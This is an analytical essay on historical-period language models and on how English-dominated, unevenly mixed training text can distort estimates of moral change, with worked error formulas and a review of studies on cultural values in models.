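Qiu and colleagues concede that their models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. They tested this by comparing each century's model with every other. Models from centuries further apart tended to have less similar worldviews, with some exceptions, but all nine were much alike on the moral foundations. They suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable throughout history. That may be true, but the models would also give similar answers if the little extra training each received had barely changed the Llama 3 model they all started from. They later trained a second set of models and compared it with an ordinary Llama 3, which is the right kind of control.

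When the larger thirteenth-century model was asked about the relation between God and the king, its published answer was that in many monarchies the king "is often considered to be appointed by God". The problem is that this compares the customs of monarchies in the detached tone of a modern encyclopedia, whereas a thirteenth-century bishop would have argued about what God had in fact ordained.

Qiu and colleagues describe their dataset as unrepresentative of most human cultures and list changes in the mix of sources as a separate possible cause of bias. Adding other cultures would create a statistical difficulty, because the combined text would no longer behave like a sample from a single population. They promise to work on this. But leaving those cultures out only hides the difficulty, because Snorri, Caxton and the American judges already in the dataset don't belong to a single population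 either.

They also doubt that any method of this kind can anticipate new moral concepts. A program can continue a trend in how strongly people condemn cruelty, but it's much less clear how it could produce an idea that no earlier text contains. This limit makes narrow sources a more serious problem. A concept that was new to English writers in 1800 may already have been old in Sanskrit or Chinese texts, and a model trained on those texts could learn it from them.

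Few people seem to have built on ProgressGym. By May 2025, only three other users had copied its code on GitHub, and PKU-Alignment had last updated it that March. No later version seems to cover more languages. Most prominent historical models since then have instead been trained from scratch, which avoids starting with a model trained on the modern web but requires far more old text.

### TypewriterLM, talkie and Ranke-4B

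*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, the English period model that Liu compared with the Chinese sources. It has 7.24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Harvard's Institutional Books supplied 97.68% of its 54 billion training tokens, and books from the British Library supplied another 1.69%. The remainder includes parliamentary debates, scientific papers and trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. The trials are one of the few parts of the corpus where servants, labourers and accused thieves speak at length, and they make up 39 million tokens, or 0.07% of the total.

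Luo and colleagues describe their corpus as centred on the United States and Britain, without records from other English-speaking regions. They say the model reflects "one possible 1913 worldview". Most of the text, though, dates from 1800 to 1900.

Luo and colleagues worked hard to keep information from after the cutoff out of their model. When they trained it to answer questions, they accepted only answers that used words from a particular old passage and common function words such as "the". They then tested the model and related ones on events from 1700 to 2025. The better of its two question-answering versions correctly described and dated 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, compared with 34.5% for talkie. It also had information about a few later events. The researchers traced what it had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a cataloguing problem. Libraries often date a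 journal by the year it began, so recent volumes of an old journal can be mistaken for nineteenth-century text.

For research on morals, such a leak is worse than a stray fact. A volume that discusses civil rights law also contains opinions about segregation, and a few of those could affect how a "1913" model talks about race. Luo and colleagues warn that their tests might not detect leaked social values. They don't measure the model's values in any other way, though they suggest historians could use the model to study values.

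Talkie, the largest of the three with 13 billion parameters, was trained on newspapers, patents and case law as well as books. Levine and colleagues say it "reflects the culture and values of the texts it was trained on". They tested its general knowledge, arithmetic, language and programming, and how improbable it rated later events, but not its values.

The choice between talkie's two versions matters for moral questions. The base version only continues text. To make the conversational version, Levine and colleagues first trained it on question-and-answer pairs from old reference works such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Anthropic's Claude judge its answers, and finished with conversations between talkie and Claude. They acknowledge that this inevitably introduces modern habits. After this process, an earlier, smaller version wrote in the numbered-list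 style of web articles. If Claude's judgements can change how talkie formats an answer, they might also change the moral judgements in its answers. Etiquette manuals add another bias because they describe how respectable people ought to behave.

In April 2026, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. Harvard's Arabic books would make up less than a thousandth of that. Collecting more text won't reduce the imbalance unless the text in other languages grows faster than the text in English.

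Göttlich and colleagues make the strongest claim about values in describing Ranke-4B. They write that models trained only on text from before a cutoff more reliably reproduce the "normative judgments" of their period, and they hope to extend measures of attitudes into the past. The project's page, as quoted in the online discussion *On what data is it trained?*, lists 80 billion training tokens and cutoffs of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. It invites readers to imagine interviewing thousands of "educated individuals from 1913". A commenter asked whether the text included Homer or the oldest Chinese and Sanskrit works, and pointed out that all the examples were about Europe.

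"Educated individuals" is more accurate than "people", but it could also describe readers in Shanghai or Cairo in 1913. Göttlich and colleagues report a warning from Ahmad, a participant in a workshop they organized, that unequal survival, digitization and language dominance shape such models, which can then reproduce colonial hierarchies. They don't say how Ranke-4B deals with this problem.

| Model | Training text | Period | What it is meant to represent | Developers' test of values |
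|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgressGym (Qiu and colleagues) | 38 gigabytes, added to Llama 3 | One century per model, 13th–21st | People of each century | 19-dimension questionnaire |
| TypewriterLM (Luo and colleagues) | 54 billion tokens | 1700–1913 | One possible worldview of 1913 | None |
| talkie (Levine and colleagues) | 260 billion tokens | Up to 1930 | The culture and values of its texts | None |
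| Ranke-4B (Göttlich and colleagues) | 80 billion tokens | Up to five cutoffs, 1913–1946 | Educated people's beliefs and moral judgements | Apparently none published |

Of the four, only ProgressGym has a published measure of values, but its models are the least historical. An obvious next experiment would be to give its questionnaire to Ranke-4B's five versions. The results would probably understate how much values changed, because a model with a 1946 cutoff can also learn from everything written before 1913.

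### Chronologic

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for checking whether a model represents the past accurately. Its 866 questions are based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Some require the model to supply facts or a missing sentence. Others require a short passage that a particular kind of writer might have produced, which is scored against what such a writer actually published.

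The team randomly selected books from Institutional Books, rejected those by famous authors, and then looked for missing perspectives. They added books by women, the autobiography of a man who had been enslaved, and English-language books published in Bombay, Madras, Peking and Tokyo. One question asks how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, from the viewpoint of Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922. Basu argued that Indians had introduced Western education themselves and had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's memorandum. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 report for the colonial government that credits Macaulay, so a model that had learned only the official view would get the question wrong.

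The results depend on the type of test. Talkie's base version did best among the open models when the test measured the probability each model assigned to the authentic answers. When models wrote their own answers to questions that required imitating a writer, talkie's conversational version scored 32.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, on a scale set so that genuine period answers average 90. Giving an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, the wrong historical context lowered its score on these questions from 68.0 to 54.3, so that model does use information about who is supposed to be writing.

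Modern models tend to exaggerate the past. Underwood and colleagues found that they use "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have and can make female characters excessively pious. This could make moral change look larger than it was, the opposite of ProgressGym's distortion. A researcher who asked GPT-5.6 to impersonate women of 1850 and of today might find a dramatic decline in piety, partly because the model exaggerated how pious women were in 1850.

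Chronologic tests historical fit rather than values, and the team acknowledges that published writing mostly records elite experience. The test draws mainly on Harvard's books, a collection that TypewriterLM and talkie also use, so both models may have trained on some of the test's source texts. The team found no sign of memorization in four modern models but didn't check talkie. The test is also unlikely to reveal what is missing from Harvard's collection.

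Underwood and colleagues also describe an experiment that would come closer to measuring moral change. A researcher would select sentences of advice from a 1910 conduct book and use a model to estimate how probable each would be in a different year, country or genre. If a rule about courtship became less probable in novels decades before it did in conduct books, that would suggest people had stopped following it while moralists still insisted on it. None of the models they tested is accurate enough for this yet, even in English.

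## How uneven text distorts an estimated trajectory

Suppose that writers' views on slavery are scored from 0 (full approval) to 1 (full condemnation), and that writers in tradition A average 0.8 in every century while writers in tradition B average 0.4. For one century, each tradition supplies half of the digital text, and a program that averages the scores across all of it gets 0.60. For the next century, A supplies 90% of the text, and the same program gets 0.76. The estimate rises by 0.16 although the average view in each tradition stayed the same.

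These scores and those in the examples below are hypothetical. Real corpora contain many traditions and much noisier scores, but the same arithmetic applies.

### The error in a single period

Let vᵢ be the average score in tradition i, wᵢ its share of the text, and pᵢ the share it should have in the population that the researcher wants to describe. The corpus gives Σwᵢvᵢ and the researcher wants Σpᵢvᵢ, so the error is

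error = Σ (wᵢ − pᵢ)vᵢ

If A and B should each count for half, the error in the later century is (0.9 − 0.5) × 0.8 + (0.1 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.16. With only two traditions, this equals A's excess share (0.4) times the gap between the two scores (0.4).

Imbalance doesn't distort the estimate on questions where the traditions agree. A corpus that is 99% English would still give the right answer about murder if writers everywhere condemned it equally. Where the traditions disagree, the error can be nearly as large as the disagreement. English makes up about 99% of ProgressGym's text. If English writers should get a tenth of the weight, and they differ from everyone else by 0.4 on some question, the error is about 0.36.

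The formula also assumes that the digital text gives the right score for each tradition, which it often won't. If the available texts in tradition i average uᵢ instead of vᵢ, the total error is

Σ (wᵢ − pᵢ)vᵢ + Σ wᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ)

The second sum covers selection within a tradition, such as the near absence of poetry from the original Shamela library. Better balance between languages does not correct this selection.

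### Change in views and change in the mix

A researcher who knows the scores and shares in two periods can split the change in the estimate exactly:

change = Σ w̄ᵢΔvᵢ + Σ v̄ᵢΔwᵢ

Here Δ means the change from one period to the next, and a bar means the average of the two periods. The first sum is change within traditions, and the second is composition change. The table applies this formula to four invented cases. Its last column gives the change the researcher wanted to measure, assuming A and B should count equally.

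| Case | A's score | B's score | A's share of text | Estimate | Within traditions | Composition | Change at equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody changes | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 50% → 90% | 0.60 → 0.76 | 0 | +0.16 | 0 |
| Both decline | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.35 | 50% → 90% | 0.60 → 0.71 | −0.05 | +0.16 | −0.05 |
| Both rise | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.40 → 0.50 | 50% → 25% | 0.60 → 0.60 | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
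| Only B changes | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.40 → 0.60 | 90% → 90% | 0.76 → 0.78 | +0.02 | 0 | +0.10 |

In the second case the estimate goes up while condemnation of slavery falls in both traditions. In the third, a real change disappears.

I expect researchers to overlook the fourth case, because the mix of texts never changes, so the composition term is zero. B changes a lot but supplies only a tenth of the text, so the estimate barely moves. Holding the mix constant prevents shifts in the mix from being mistaken for moral change, but the estimate still mostly reflects whichever tradition supplied the most text.

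The same split works for genres or sources. For ProgressGym, a researcher could rate the religious content of early printed books and legal documents separately in each century, hold their shares fixed, and see how much of the decline in religion remains. Qiu and colleagues suggest careful curation or reweighting, but their paper doesn't include such a split. This comparison is only possible for centuries in which the sources overlap. If sermons appear only in the earlier period and court opinions only in the later one, nobody can tell from the corpus whether sermons changed.

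### What extrapolation does to the error

Qiu and colleagues prove that ProgressGym's extrapolation methods amount to drawing a polynomial through the most recent centuries and reading off its value at a later one. If f(n) is the quantity for century n, first-order extrapolation draws a straight line through two centuries and forecasts one century ahead:

f(n + 1) = 2f(n) − f(n − 1)

In the opening example, linear extrapolation gives 2 × 0.76 − 0.60 = 0.92, although neither tradition has ever scored above 0.8 and no mixture of them could.

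This rule carries a constant error into the forecast unchanged, since 2e − e = e. If the error grows from one century to the next, it is larger still in the forecast. In the example, it rises from 0 in the first century to 0.16 in the second and 0.32 in the forecast. If each century's estimate has an independent random error of typical size σ, the forecast's typical error is √5 σ, or about 2.2 times as large.

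The second-order version in the experiments forecasts two centuries ahead from three. Working out the theorem's formula for that case gives

f(n + 2) = 6f(n) − 8f(n − 1) + 3f(n − 2)

which multiplies random error by about 10. A sudden change of sources is worse. If the errors in the three centuries are 0, 0 and 0.16, the forecast is off by 0.96 on a scale that only runs from 0 to 1.

In practice, ProgressGym doesn't extrapolate value scores. It extrapolates preferences between pairs of answers, and f in the theorem is the training objective that those preferences produce. For each century, a pair is marked +1 if the model of that century prefers answer X and −1 if it prefers answer Y. The extrapolated number determines how many copies of the pair go into the AI's training data, up to five. By the theorem's formulas, the results would be:

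| Preferred answer in three successive centuries | First-order, one century ahead | Second-order, two centuries ahead |
|---|---|---|
| X, X, X | X, 1 copy | X, 1 copy |
| X, X, Y | Y, 3 copies | Y, 5 copies (11 without the cap) |
| X, Y, Y | Y, 1 copy | X, 5 copies |

Recently changed preferences therefore count three to five times as much as stable ones. That makes sense if people's views changed, but a switch from X to Y gets the same extra weight if it happened only because court opinions replaced sermons in a century model's training text. The result in the last row is stranger. When a preference changed once and then held steady, the second-order rule gives a maximum-strength forecast that it will return to the old view.

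It is somewhat unclear which extrapolation rule the experiments used, because the paper's definition and theorem appear to be one order apart. In the main text, Qiu and colleagues define M-th order extrapolation by requiring the M-th difference between successive observations to be zero. For M = 1, this means the next century equals the present one, so the forecast in the example would be 0.76. Under the theorem, M = 1 instead gives a straight line, which has a zero second difference, and a forecast of 0.92. A footnote treats simply following current preferences as order zero, which fits the theorem.

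The software's documentation, PKU-Alignment's *Examinee*, describes how the extrapolation methods connect to the benchmark but gives no formula. Only the source code can settle whether first-order extrapolation follows a straight line or merely copies current preferences. The published scores suggest copying, since with DPO, first-order extrapolation scored within 2% of following current preferences in every comparison. But the century models are so alike that a straight-line rule might have scored about the same.

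ProgressGym's benchmark can't detect composition error either, because it compares a forecast with the models of later centuries, which were trained on the same changing mix of sources. It treats closeness to later centuries as progress, so any change in sources counts as an improvement. An AI that correctly predicted a shift towards American legal prose would therefore earn a higher score for predicting moral progress.

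### Reweighting and its cost

Researchers can correct for this imbalance by giving scarce texts more weight. If a corpus has 99 English texts and one Arabic text, and the two languages should count equally, the Arabic text needs 99 times the weight of each English text, but half of the average then depends on one author.

The *effective sample size* measures this cost. It is the number of equally weighted texts that would give an equally precise average:

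n_eff = (Σa)² / Σa²

where a is the weight of each text. Here the weights add up to 198 and their squares to 9,900, so n_eff = 198² / 9,900 ≈ 4. The researcher has collected 100 texts and has the precision of four.

Reweighting can still reduce the total error. Suppose that texts in each language typically differ from that language's average by 0.2. The reweighted estimate then has a random error of about 0.10, compared with 0.02 without weights. If the English and Arabic averages differ by 0.4, the unweighted estimate has a bias of 0.49 × 0.4, or about 0.20, and reweighting roughly halves the total error. If they differ by only 0.1, the bias is about 0.05 and reweighting makes the estimate worse. Reweighting helps only when the averages differ by more than about 0.2, and a researcher with a single Arabic text can't know whether they do.

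A corpus of a million texts in the same proportions has an effective sample of about 40,000, which is ample for most purposes. But estimating a trajectory means dividing the texts by period and subject, which makes each sample much smaller. Harvard's collection has perhaps 50 Arabic volumes per decade on law, religion and philosophy, and about 7,500 in English if the same fraction of English books qualifies. Giving each language half the weight leaves an effective sample of about 200 volumes. That might be enough to estimate an average, but the effective sample is smaller if the Arabic volumes aren't independent, for example because they quote one another or include several editions of one author's work.

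Forecasting requires more precise data than estimating an average. If each of two periods has a sample of 100 texts like the one above, straight-line extrapolation increases the random error from 0.10 in each period's average to about 0.22 in the forecast. When the forecast is 0.6, the true value could then easily be 0.4 or 0.8. Correcting the balance has replaced a confident, wrong forecast with one that is hardly informative but more accurately reflects what the researcher knows.

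Reweighting can't correct for a tradition with no text, because there is nothing to weight. The researcher can only state the limits within which the overall average must fall. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the missing tradition should count for a quarter of the average, and the other traditions average 0.6. The overall average could then be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the missing tradition's score. A range this wide will often include the previous period's average, in which case the researcher can't tell whether the average rose or fell.

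Heavier weights also magnify selection within a tradition. If the one Arabic text is by a jurist, a weight of 99 makes that jurist's writing count for half the corpus. Qiu and colleagues state that nobody can get an unbiased estimate from a biased one without a model of how the sample arose. For an archive, that model would have to describe who wrote, what survived and which pages people chose to transcribe.

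### Language models don't simply average

The error formula describes word counts and average ratings quite well. A language model is different, because it can learn several traditions at once and switch between them according to context. Ideally, the weight it gives tradition i in answering a question is proportional to

wᵢ × P(question | tradition i)

where the second factor is how likely that tradition is to produce a question with that wording. Suppose that A supplies 90% of the training text, and that a modern English questionnaire is ten times as likely to resemble A's writing as B's. A's weight in the answer is then 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01), or about 99%. The model gives almost exactly A's view, even though it has learned something about B's.

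A researcher who asks the question in the style of tradition B may be able to recover B's answer from a model trained on a badly unbalanced corpus, provided the corpus contained enough of B for the model to learn it. The question's wording then matters as much as each tradition's share of the corpus, so a single questionnaire in modern English is a poor way to find out what the model has learned.

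Training on preferences can push a model further towards the majority. Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer X to answer Y. RLHF looks for the behaviour with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for departing from the model it started with. If that model chose X and Y equally often, the ideal result has odds of

(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

in favour of X, where β is the weight on the penalty. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the trained AI chooses X 98% of the time. DPO has the same ideal solution. A modest majority has become near unanimity.

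*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this kind of failure "preference collapse" and proposes replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards varied answers. The term is chosen to make the AI's answers match the preferences in the reward model, so a 60–40 split would stay 60–40. In tests on two open models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, the method improved the match with human preferences by 29% to 41%. But it can only preserve the split it is given, so if the corpus has turned a 50–50 disagreement into 90–10, the AI will learn 90–10.

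The century models in ProgressGym probably show less composition error than the formula implies, because they all started from Llama 3 and changed little. If a model's answers were nine tenths Llama 3 and one tenth historical text, the false rise of 0.16 in the opening example would shrink to 0.016, and any real change would shrink by the same factor. The century-by-century ratings of religion come directly from the text, so their composition error isn't reduced in this way.

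### Traditions influence one another

The formula treats A and B as separate, but writers read each other across languages. Yan Fu translated John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* into Chinese in 1903, and Voltaire had used Confucius to criticize the French church in the eighteenth century. Such borrowing can reduce the error. If Chinese opinion followed English opinion on some question, English text is a better guide to Chinese views than its origin suggests.

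Uneven text makes forecasts harder, even for someone who cares only about the tradition with plenty of text. Suppose that tradition A, which has plenty of text, starts at 0.8, and tradition B, whose text is missing, starts at 0.4. In each period, both move a tenth of the way towards each other's view, so A falls to 0.76 after the first. A researcher who can see only A can't tell that B is causing the change, and would fit a straight line and forecast 0.40 after ten periods. But the pull weakens as the two views converge on 0.6, so A will be at about 0.62.

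A model trained only on British writing about widow burning would miss Bengali reformers such as Rammohun Roy and might attribute the turn against the practice entirely to British opinion.

In conference slides, Qiu and colleagues say that ProgressGym allows researchers to learn "universal mechanics of moral progress" from history. Traditions with very different values could still share such mechanics, which might be processes such as contact, argument and imitation. But testing whether they are universal requires more than one tradition. A researcher could learn the pattern of change from English text and check whether it predicts Chinese or Arabic text from later periods.

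Qiu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning is difficult here because human history provides only one trajectory, and they suggest using synthetic data. Keeping the traditions separate would also provide several real trajectories. These wouldn't be independent, for the reasons above, but even imperfect ones seem more informative than synthetic ones.

### One scale for every tradition

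Averaging 0.8 from one tradition with 0.4 from another makes sense only if the numbers mean the same thing in both. Some mistakes about this do more damage than others.

If translation makes every score in tradition B 0.1 too low, B's trend is still correct, because the error cancels when the researcher subtracts one period from another. The average across all traditions can still show a false trend, because the error lowers it more when B makes up a larger share of the text. If the instrument also exaggerates or understates differences within B, only the direction of B's trend is reliable. Comparing directions of change within each tradition is therefore much safer than comparing levels between traditions.

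Some views don't fit on a scale from approval to condemnation. Classical Muslim jurists accepted slavery as lawful, but they treated freeing a slave as a pious act and required it as atonement for certain sins. They had a developed position on what a slave owner ought to do, which is a different question from whether slavery should be abolished. A jurist could come to insist much more strongly on freeing slaves without moving any closer to abolition. A single score would probably place these jurists near the middle, wrongly implying that they were halfway to being abolitionists, and it would either miss such a change or record it as a move toward abolition.

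The ProgressGym paper describes its approach as strictly value-neutral, with no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but also says the first answer to each question in its questionnaire is the "progressively-inclined" one. This wording may just be loose, since the first answer in a published example favours being a team player over expressing oneself. Either way, someone had to decide which answer scores higher, and writers in another tradition might have distinguished between the answers differently.

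Researchers need a common scale to tell whether two societies moved in the same direction. They could keep one and have specialists in each tradition use it to score a sample of passages, noting which passages don't fit it well. Averaging the scores is reasonable if bad fits are rare, but the average doesn't mean much if they make up a third of the passages on slavery.

### Whose values the average should represent

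Every estimate of the error depends on p, and researchers cannot get p from any archive. In the opening example, the later estimate of 0.76 is 0.16 too high if A and B should count equally. If the researcher instead weights by population, and B had four fifths of the people, the correct figure is 0.48 and the estimate is 0.28 too high.

Weighting societies by population is the most natural choice for a claim about humanity. In 1800 about a third of the world's people lived in China and fewer than one in fifty in Britain and Ireland. But most of those people left no writing, so population weights would treat the texts of a small class of Chinese scholars and officials as if they expressed the views of hundreds of millions of peasants. Weighting societies by how much they wrote in total avoids this problem, but it counts societies with little writing for almost nothing.

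Giving each tradition equal weight protects small ones, but the result depends on where the researcher draws the boundaries between traditions, and the texts don't determine which boundaries are right. Europe gets a quarter of the weight if the list is European, Chinese, Arabic and Indic, but half if English, French and German replace European as separate traditions.

Population shares also change over time. If A's population grows faster than B's and its share rises from 50% to 60%, the average of everyone's views rises by 0.04 even though views within each tradition stay the same. This is a real change in a description of what humanity valued in each century, but a researcher studying how people come to reject slavery should treat it as another composition effect and hold p fixed.

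These choices are ethical as well as technical, because they determine whose disagreement counts. Averages of public opinion also give no special weight to the people a practice harms. If a tenth of a society is enslaved, averaging by population gives enslaved people's views on slavery a tenth of the weight, and averaging by surviving text gives them almost none. Qiu and colleagues mention social choice theory, the study of how to combine conflicting preferences, as a possible tool for deciding what values an AI should adopt. Researchers face the same problem earlier, when they decide what the historical values were.

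Some uses don't need an average. A developer who wants an AI to consider moral arguments that English writers overlooked needs the training text to include those arguments in enough contexts for the model to learn them. For this purpose p hardly matters, and whether the arguments make up 1% or 10% of the corpus matters only if it affects how well the model learns them.

When researchers need an average, they can publish it for several values of p, alongside the trajectory of each tradition. If every tradition moved in the same direction, any fixed set of weights gives a trend in that direction, and the choice of weights affects only its size. If some rose while others fell, a single trend for humanity depends mostly on the weights chosen.

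## Experiments on training text and the values models express

Nobody seems to have trained matched models on balanced and unbalanced archives and compared how their moral answers change across periods. Researchers could build two sets of period models that differ only in their training text, with one set using mostly English archives and the other using equal shares of English, Chinese, Arabic and Indic writing. They would ask both sets the same moral questions for each century. Until someone does this, estimates of the distortion depend on arithmetic like the error formula, which fits averaged scores better than it fits language models.

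Some existing experiments control the training text but barely measure values. Others measure values in models whose training text is mostly secret.

### Changing the training text

In the most tightly controlled study, *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether a second language changes how a model represents English concepts. They trained 40 small models (310 million parameters each) on English alone or on English and one of eight other languages, which included Chinese and Persian but no Arabic, Indic or African language.

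A line from a model's list of numbers for "red" to its list for "white" forms a scale, and the position of "wedding dress" on it shows which colour the model associates more closely with the dress. The team used 50 such scales, ten of them about values and norms, such as individualism to collectivism. They used 3,000 common words to line up each pair of models, then compared the positions of 1,000 other concepts. Two English-only models with different random starting points also disagree a little, so the researchers subtracted that disagreement:

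excess = disagreement between English-only and bilingual models − average disagreement between English-only models

Every bilingual model read about 50 million tokens of English and 50 million of its second language.

| Comparison | English-only model's text | Median excess |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same amount of English, same documents | 50 million tokens | 0.16 |
| Same amount of English, different documents | 50 million tokens | 0.18 |
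| Same total training, same documents | 100 million tokens | 0.53 |
| Same total training, different documents | 100 million tokens | 0.32 |

The excess was positive for all eight languages in all four comparisons, though some margins of error are wide and each bilingual condition had only one random starting point. Different languages could also move the same English concept in opposite directions.

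The two models in each row differ in more than the second language. In the first two rows, the bilingual model was trained for twice as long, and in the last two, it was trained on half as much English. Neither difference can explain all four rows, but both could contribute. Training more models on English and meaningless text would help show how much of the effect comes from the second language itself.

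Mukherjee and colleagues measured internal representations rather than answers, and they didn't divide the text by period. Their results suggest that adding a Chinese archive could change what a model learns about English moral words. The results don't show whether the model would then express values closer to those of Chinese writers, or whether a trend would change.

A historical version looks feasible, because these models are trained on at most 100 million tokens each and the open Chinese and Arabic collections each contain more than a billion characters or words. The main obstacle for Chinese would be dating the texts. Models this small couldn't answer a questionnaire sensibly, but researchers could compare the probabilities the models assign to moral sentences.

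Researchers have trained larger matched families of models for other purposes. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compares mixes of 25 to 400 languages, each with 100 billion tokens. With languages in their natural proportions, the English score on a test of choosing story endings fell slightly, from 75.1% with 25 languages to 73.8% with 400. With a kind of sampling that developers use to give small languages more weight, the scores were 63.6% and 62.3%. These tests measured ability, but researchers could also test models like these for the values they express.

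Where a text was written can affect what a model learns, even within one language. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on English-language news from Africa, America, Asia and Europe. They trained each model on 41.9 billion tokens. Leaving out one continent made the model worse at predicting that continent's news, and labels showing where each article came from didn't make up for the missing text. This supports collecting English writing from Lagos or Calcutta as well as from London, because text from one place is an imperfect substitute for text from another.

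In the same project, Mukherjee and colleagues placed models on a cultural map built from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about morality, politics and religion. They asked the models to answer as people from 15 different countries. In the 1-billion-parameter models, answers were on average 1.42 map units from the requested country with source labels and 6.91 without. The gap was smaller in the 3-billion-parameter models, where the averages were 2.61 and 5.79. The answers moved in the right direction but rarely identified the exact country.

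Both kinds of model were trained on the same articles, so a corpus's language shares don't fully determine the values a model expresses. But the comparison seems to combine the effect of labels in training with the effect of labels in the questions. In a separate test of facts that differ between countries, every question included labels, and training with labels raised the rate at which the larger model correctly switched its preferred answer only from 21.4% to 24.1%.

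Evidence that changing the mix of training text changes a model's answers to moral questions is mostly indirect. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) cites two studies in which training on text in a culture's main language made models' answers fit that culture better. It also reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek removed text reflecting US-specific views before training its DeepSeek-V2 model, which then did worse on US-focused alignment tests. This result suggests that the selection of training text matters, but the evidence would be stronger with a comparison to an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered text.

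A model's knowledge of a culture is easier to improve than the values it expresses. *Marco-MoE* (2026) finds that adding artificially generated text about particular cultures consistently raised scores on questions about local culture. These gains are weak evidence about values, because a model can know that Confucian writers valued obedience to parents without giving that duty any weight in its own answers.

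### Comparing models with people

If training text determined values in a simple way, Chinese models should answer more like Chinese people. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models a 36-item moral questionnaire and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. Each model answered 20 times in each condition, and the researchers compared the average answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American participants.

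All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese participants. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Chinese participants was 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. A small version of DeepSeek-V2, presumably trained on the same filtered text, also answered more like Americans on the moral questionnaire.

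That questionnaire is a poor measure, because even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese participants' answers. However, the answers of all 20 models leaned further towards the Americans' than the Chinese average did.

Asking in the local language slightly raised the models' similarity to the matching population, by 0.042 on the World Values Survey questions and 0.017 on the moral questionnaire. Telling the model that it was Chinese or American had a similar effect. These models are more than a year old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

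*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports similar results with a different task. Models predicted how appropriate people in 90 societies would consider everyday behaviours. For 16 of these societies, the researchers repeated part of the test in local languages. The models' errors fell by 0.02 to 0.11 scale points, and their estimates recovered 22% to 69% of the variation between societies that they had missed in English. Every model still underestimated how much the societies differed.

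A model that understates differences between societies might also understate differences between centuries. Underwood and colleagues found the opposite error when they asked modern models to imitate past writers, so whether models understate or overstate differences may depend on the task.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) separates the effect of prompting in the local language from the effect of naming the user's country. When the prompt already named the country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's answers more collectivist and Gemini's less collectivist. At least one of these shifts must therefore be a poor guide to what speakers of those languages value.

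Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, offer the strongest challenge to explanations based on training text. They gave twelve models ten survey questions and used the answers to place the models on a map of 88 countries. Every model that answered enough questions landed in the half of the map associated with self-expression, where Western countries typically fall. These models included three Qwen models from China, which were trained heavily on Chinese text.

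Nguyen and Ahmad also tested AceGPT, a model with extra training on Arabic text. It refused to answer a question about national pride, so it could not be placed on the map. When they filled in a neutral answer for illustration, its nearest neighbours were in East Asia and Eastern Europe, and no Arab country was nearby. This is weak evidence about the effect of Arabic training text, because it comes from one model that refused a question and every question was asked in English.

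Their more general finding is that the measurements are unreliable. For each model and question, they added up the variation across repeated runs and 30 wordings of the instructions, then compared it with the differences between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation across runs + variation across wordings) / variation between models

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 pairs of model and question, or 42%. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 map units, about the distance between some countries. The ratio is high partly because the models are so similar, but century models can also be very similar. ProgressGym's questionnaire reduces this noise by averaging answers over several wordings. Its users would still need to show that the remaining noise is smaller than the differences between centuries.

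These comparisons can show whose present-day answers a model resembles, but not why, because companies rarely publish their training mixes. They also can't show whether a model has learned how values changed. The World Values Survey could help test this, since it has repeated questions since 1981. Researchers could train models on text from several countries up to 1985, 1995 and 2005, and check whether the models' answers changed in the same direction as people's. The survey covers a short period, but it provides real answers to compare with.

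### Transfer between languages and later training

A model can use what it learned in one language when it answers in another. This could make the imbalance less harmful, because a model that has learned to follow legal reasoning in English may need less Arabic text to learn from an Arabic legal opinion. But the same transfer could also carry values from English text into Arabic answers. The lean toward American values in models prompted in Chinese is consistent with such a transfer of values, but it has other possible explanations.

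Transfer between languages is incomplete. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), researchers translated models' answers from several languages into English, and another model could still match most of them to the culture of the original language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) finds that the same models give different moral profiles in six languages. Care scored fairly high in most of them, while loyalty, authority, sanctity and fairness varied more. The researchers don't take these questionnaire results as direct evidence of a model's values.

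For historical models, the useful experiment would compare a model trained only on nineteenth-century Arabic with one trained on the same Arabic plus English. If the second gave more English-like answers to moral questions in Arabic, the English text would be distorting what the model had learned from Arabic writers. If the second were only more fluent, the English text would be helping.

Later training can also change a model's values, whatever text it first learned from. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares versions of the same models before and after developers taught them to follow instructions. The models had already learned from ordinary text to distinguish five kinds of moral concern. Later training changed how they represented these concerns, much more in some model families than in others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a measure of inconsistency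 in moral direction fell from 33% to 4%.

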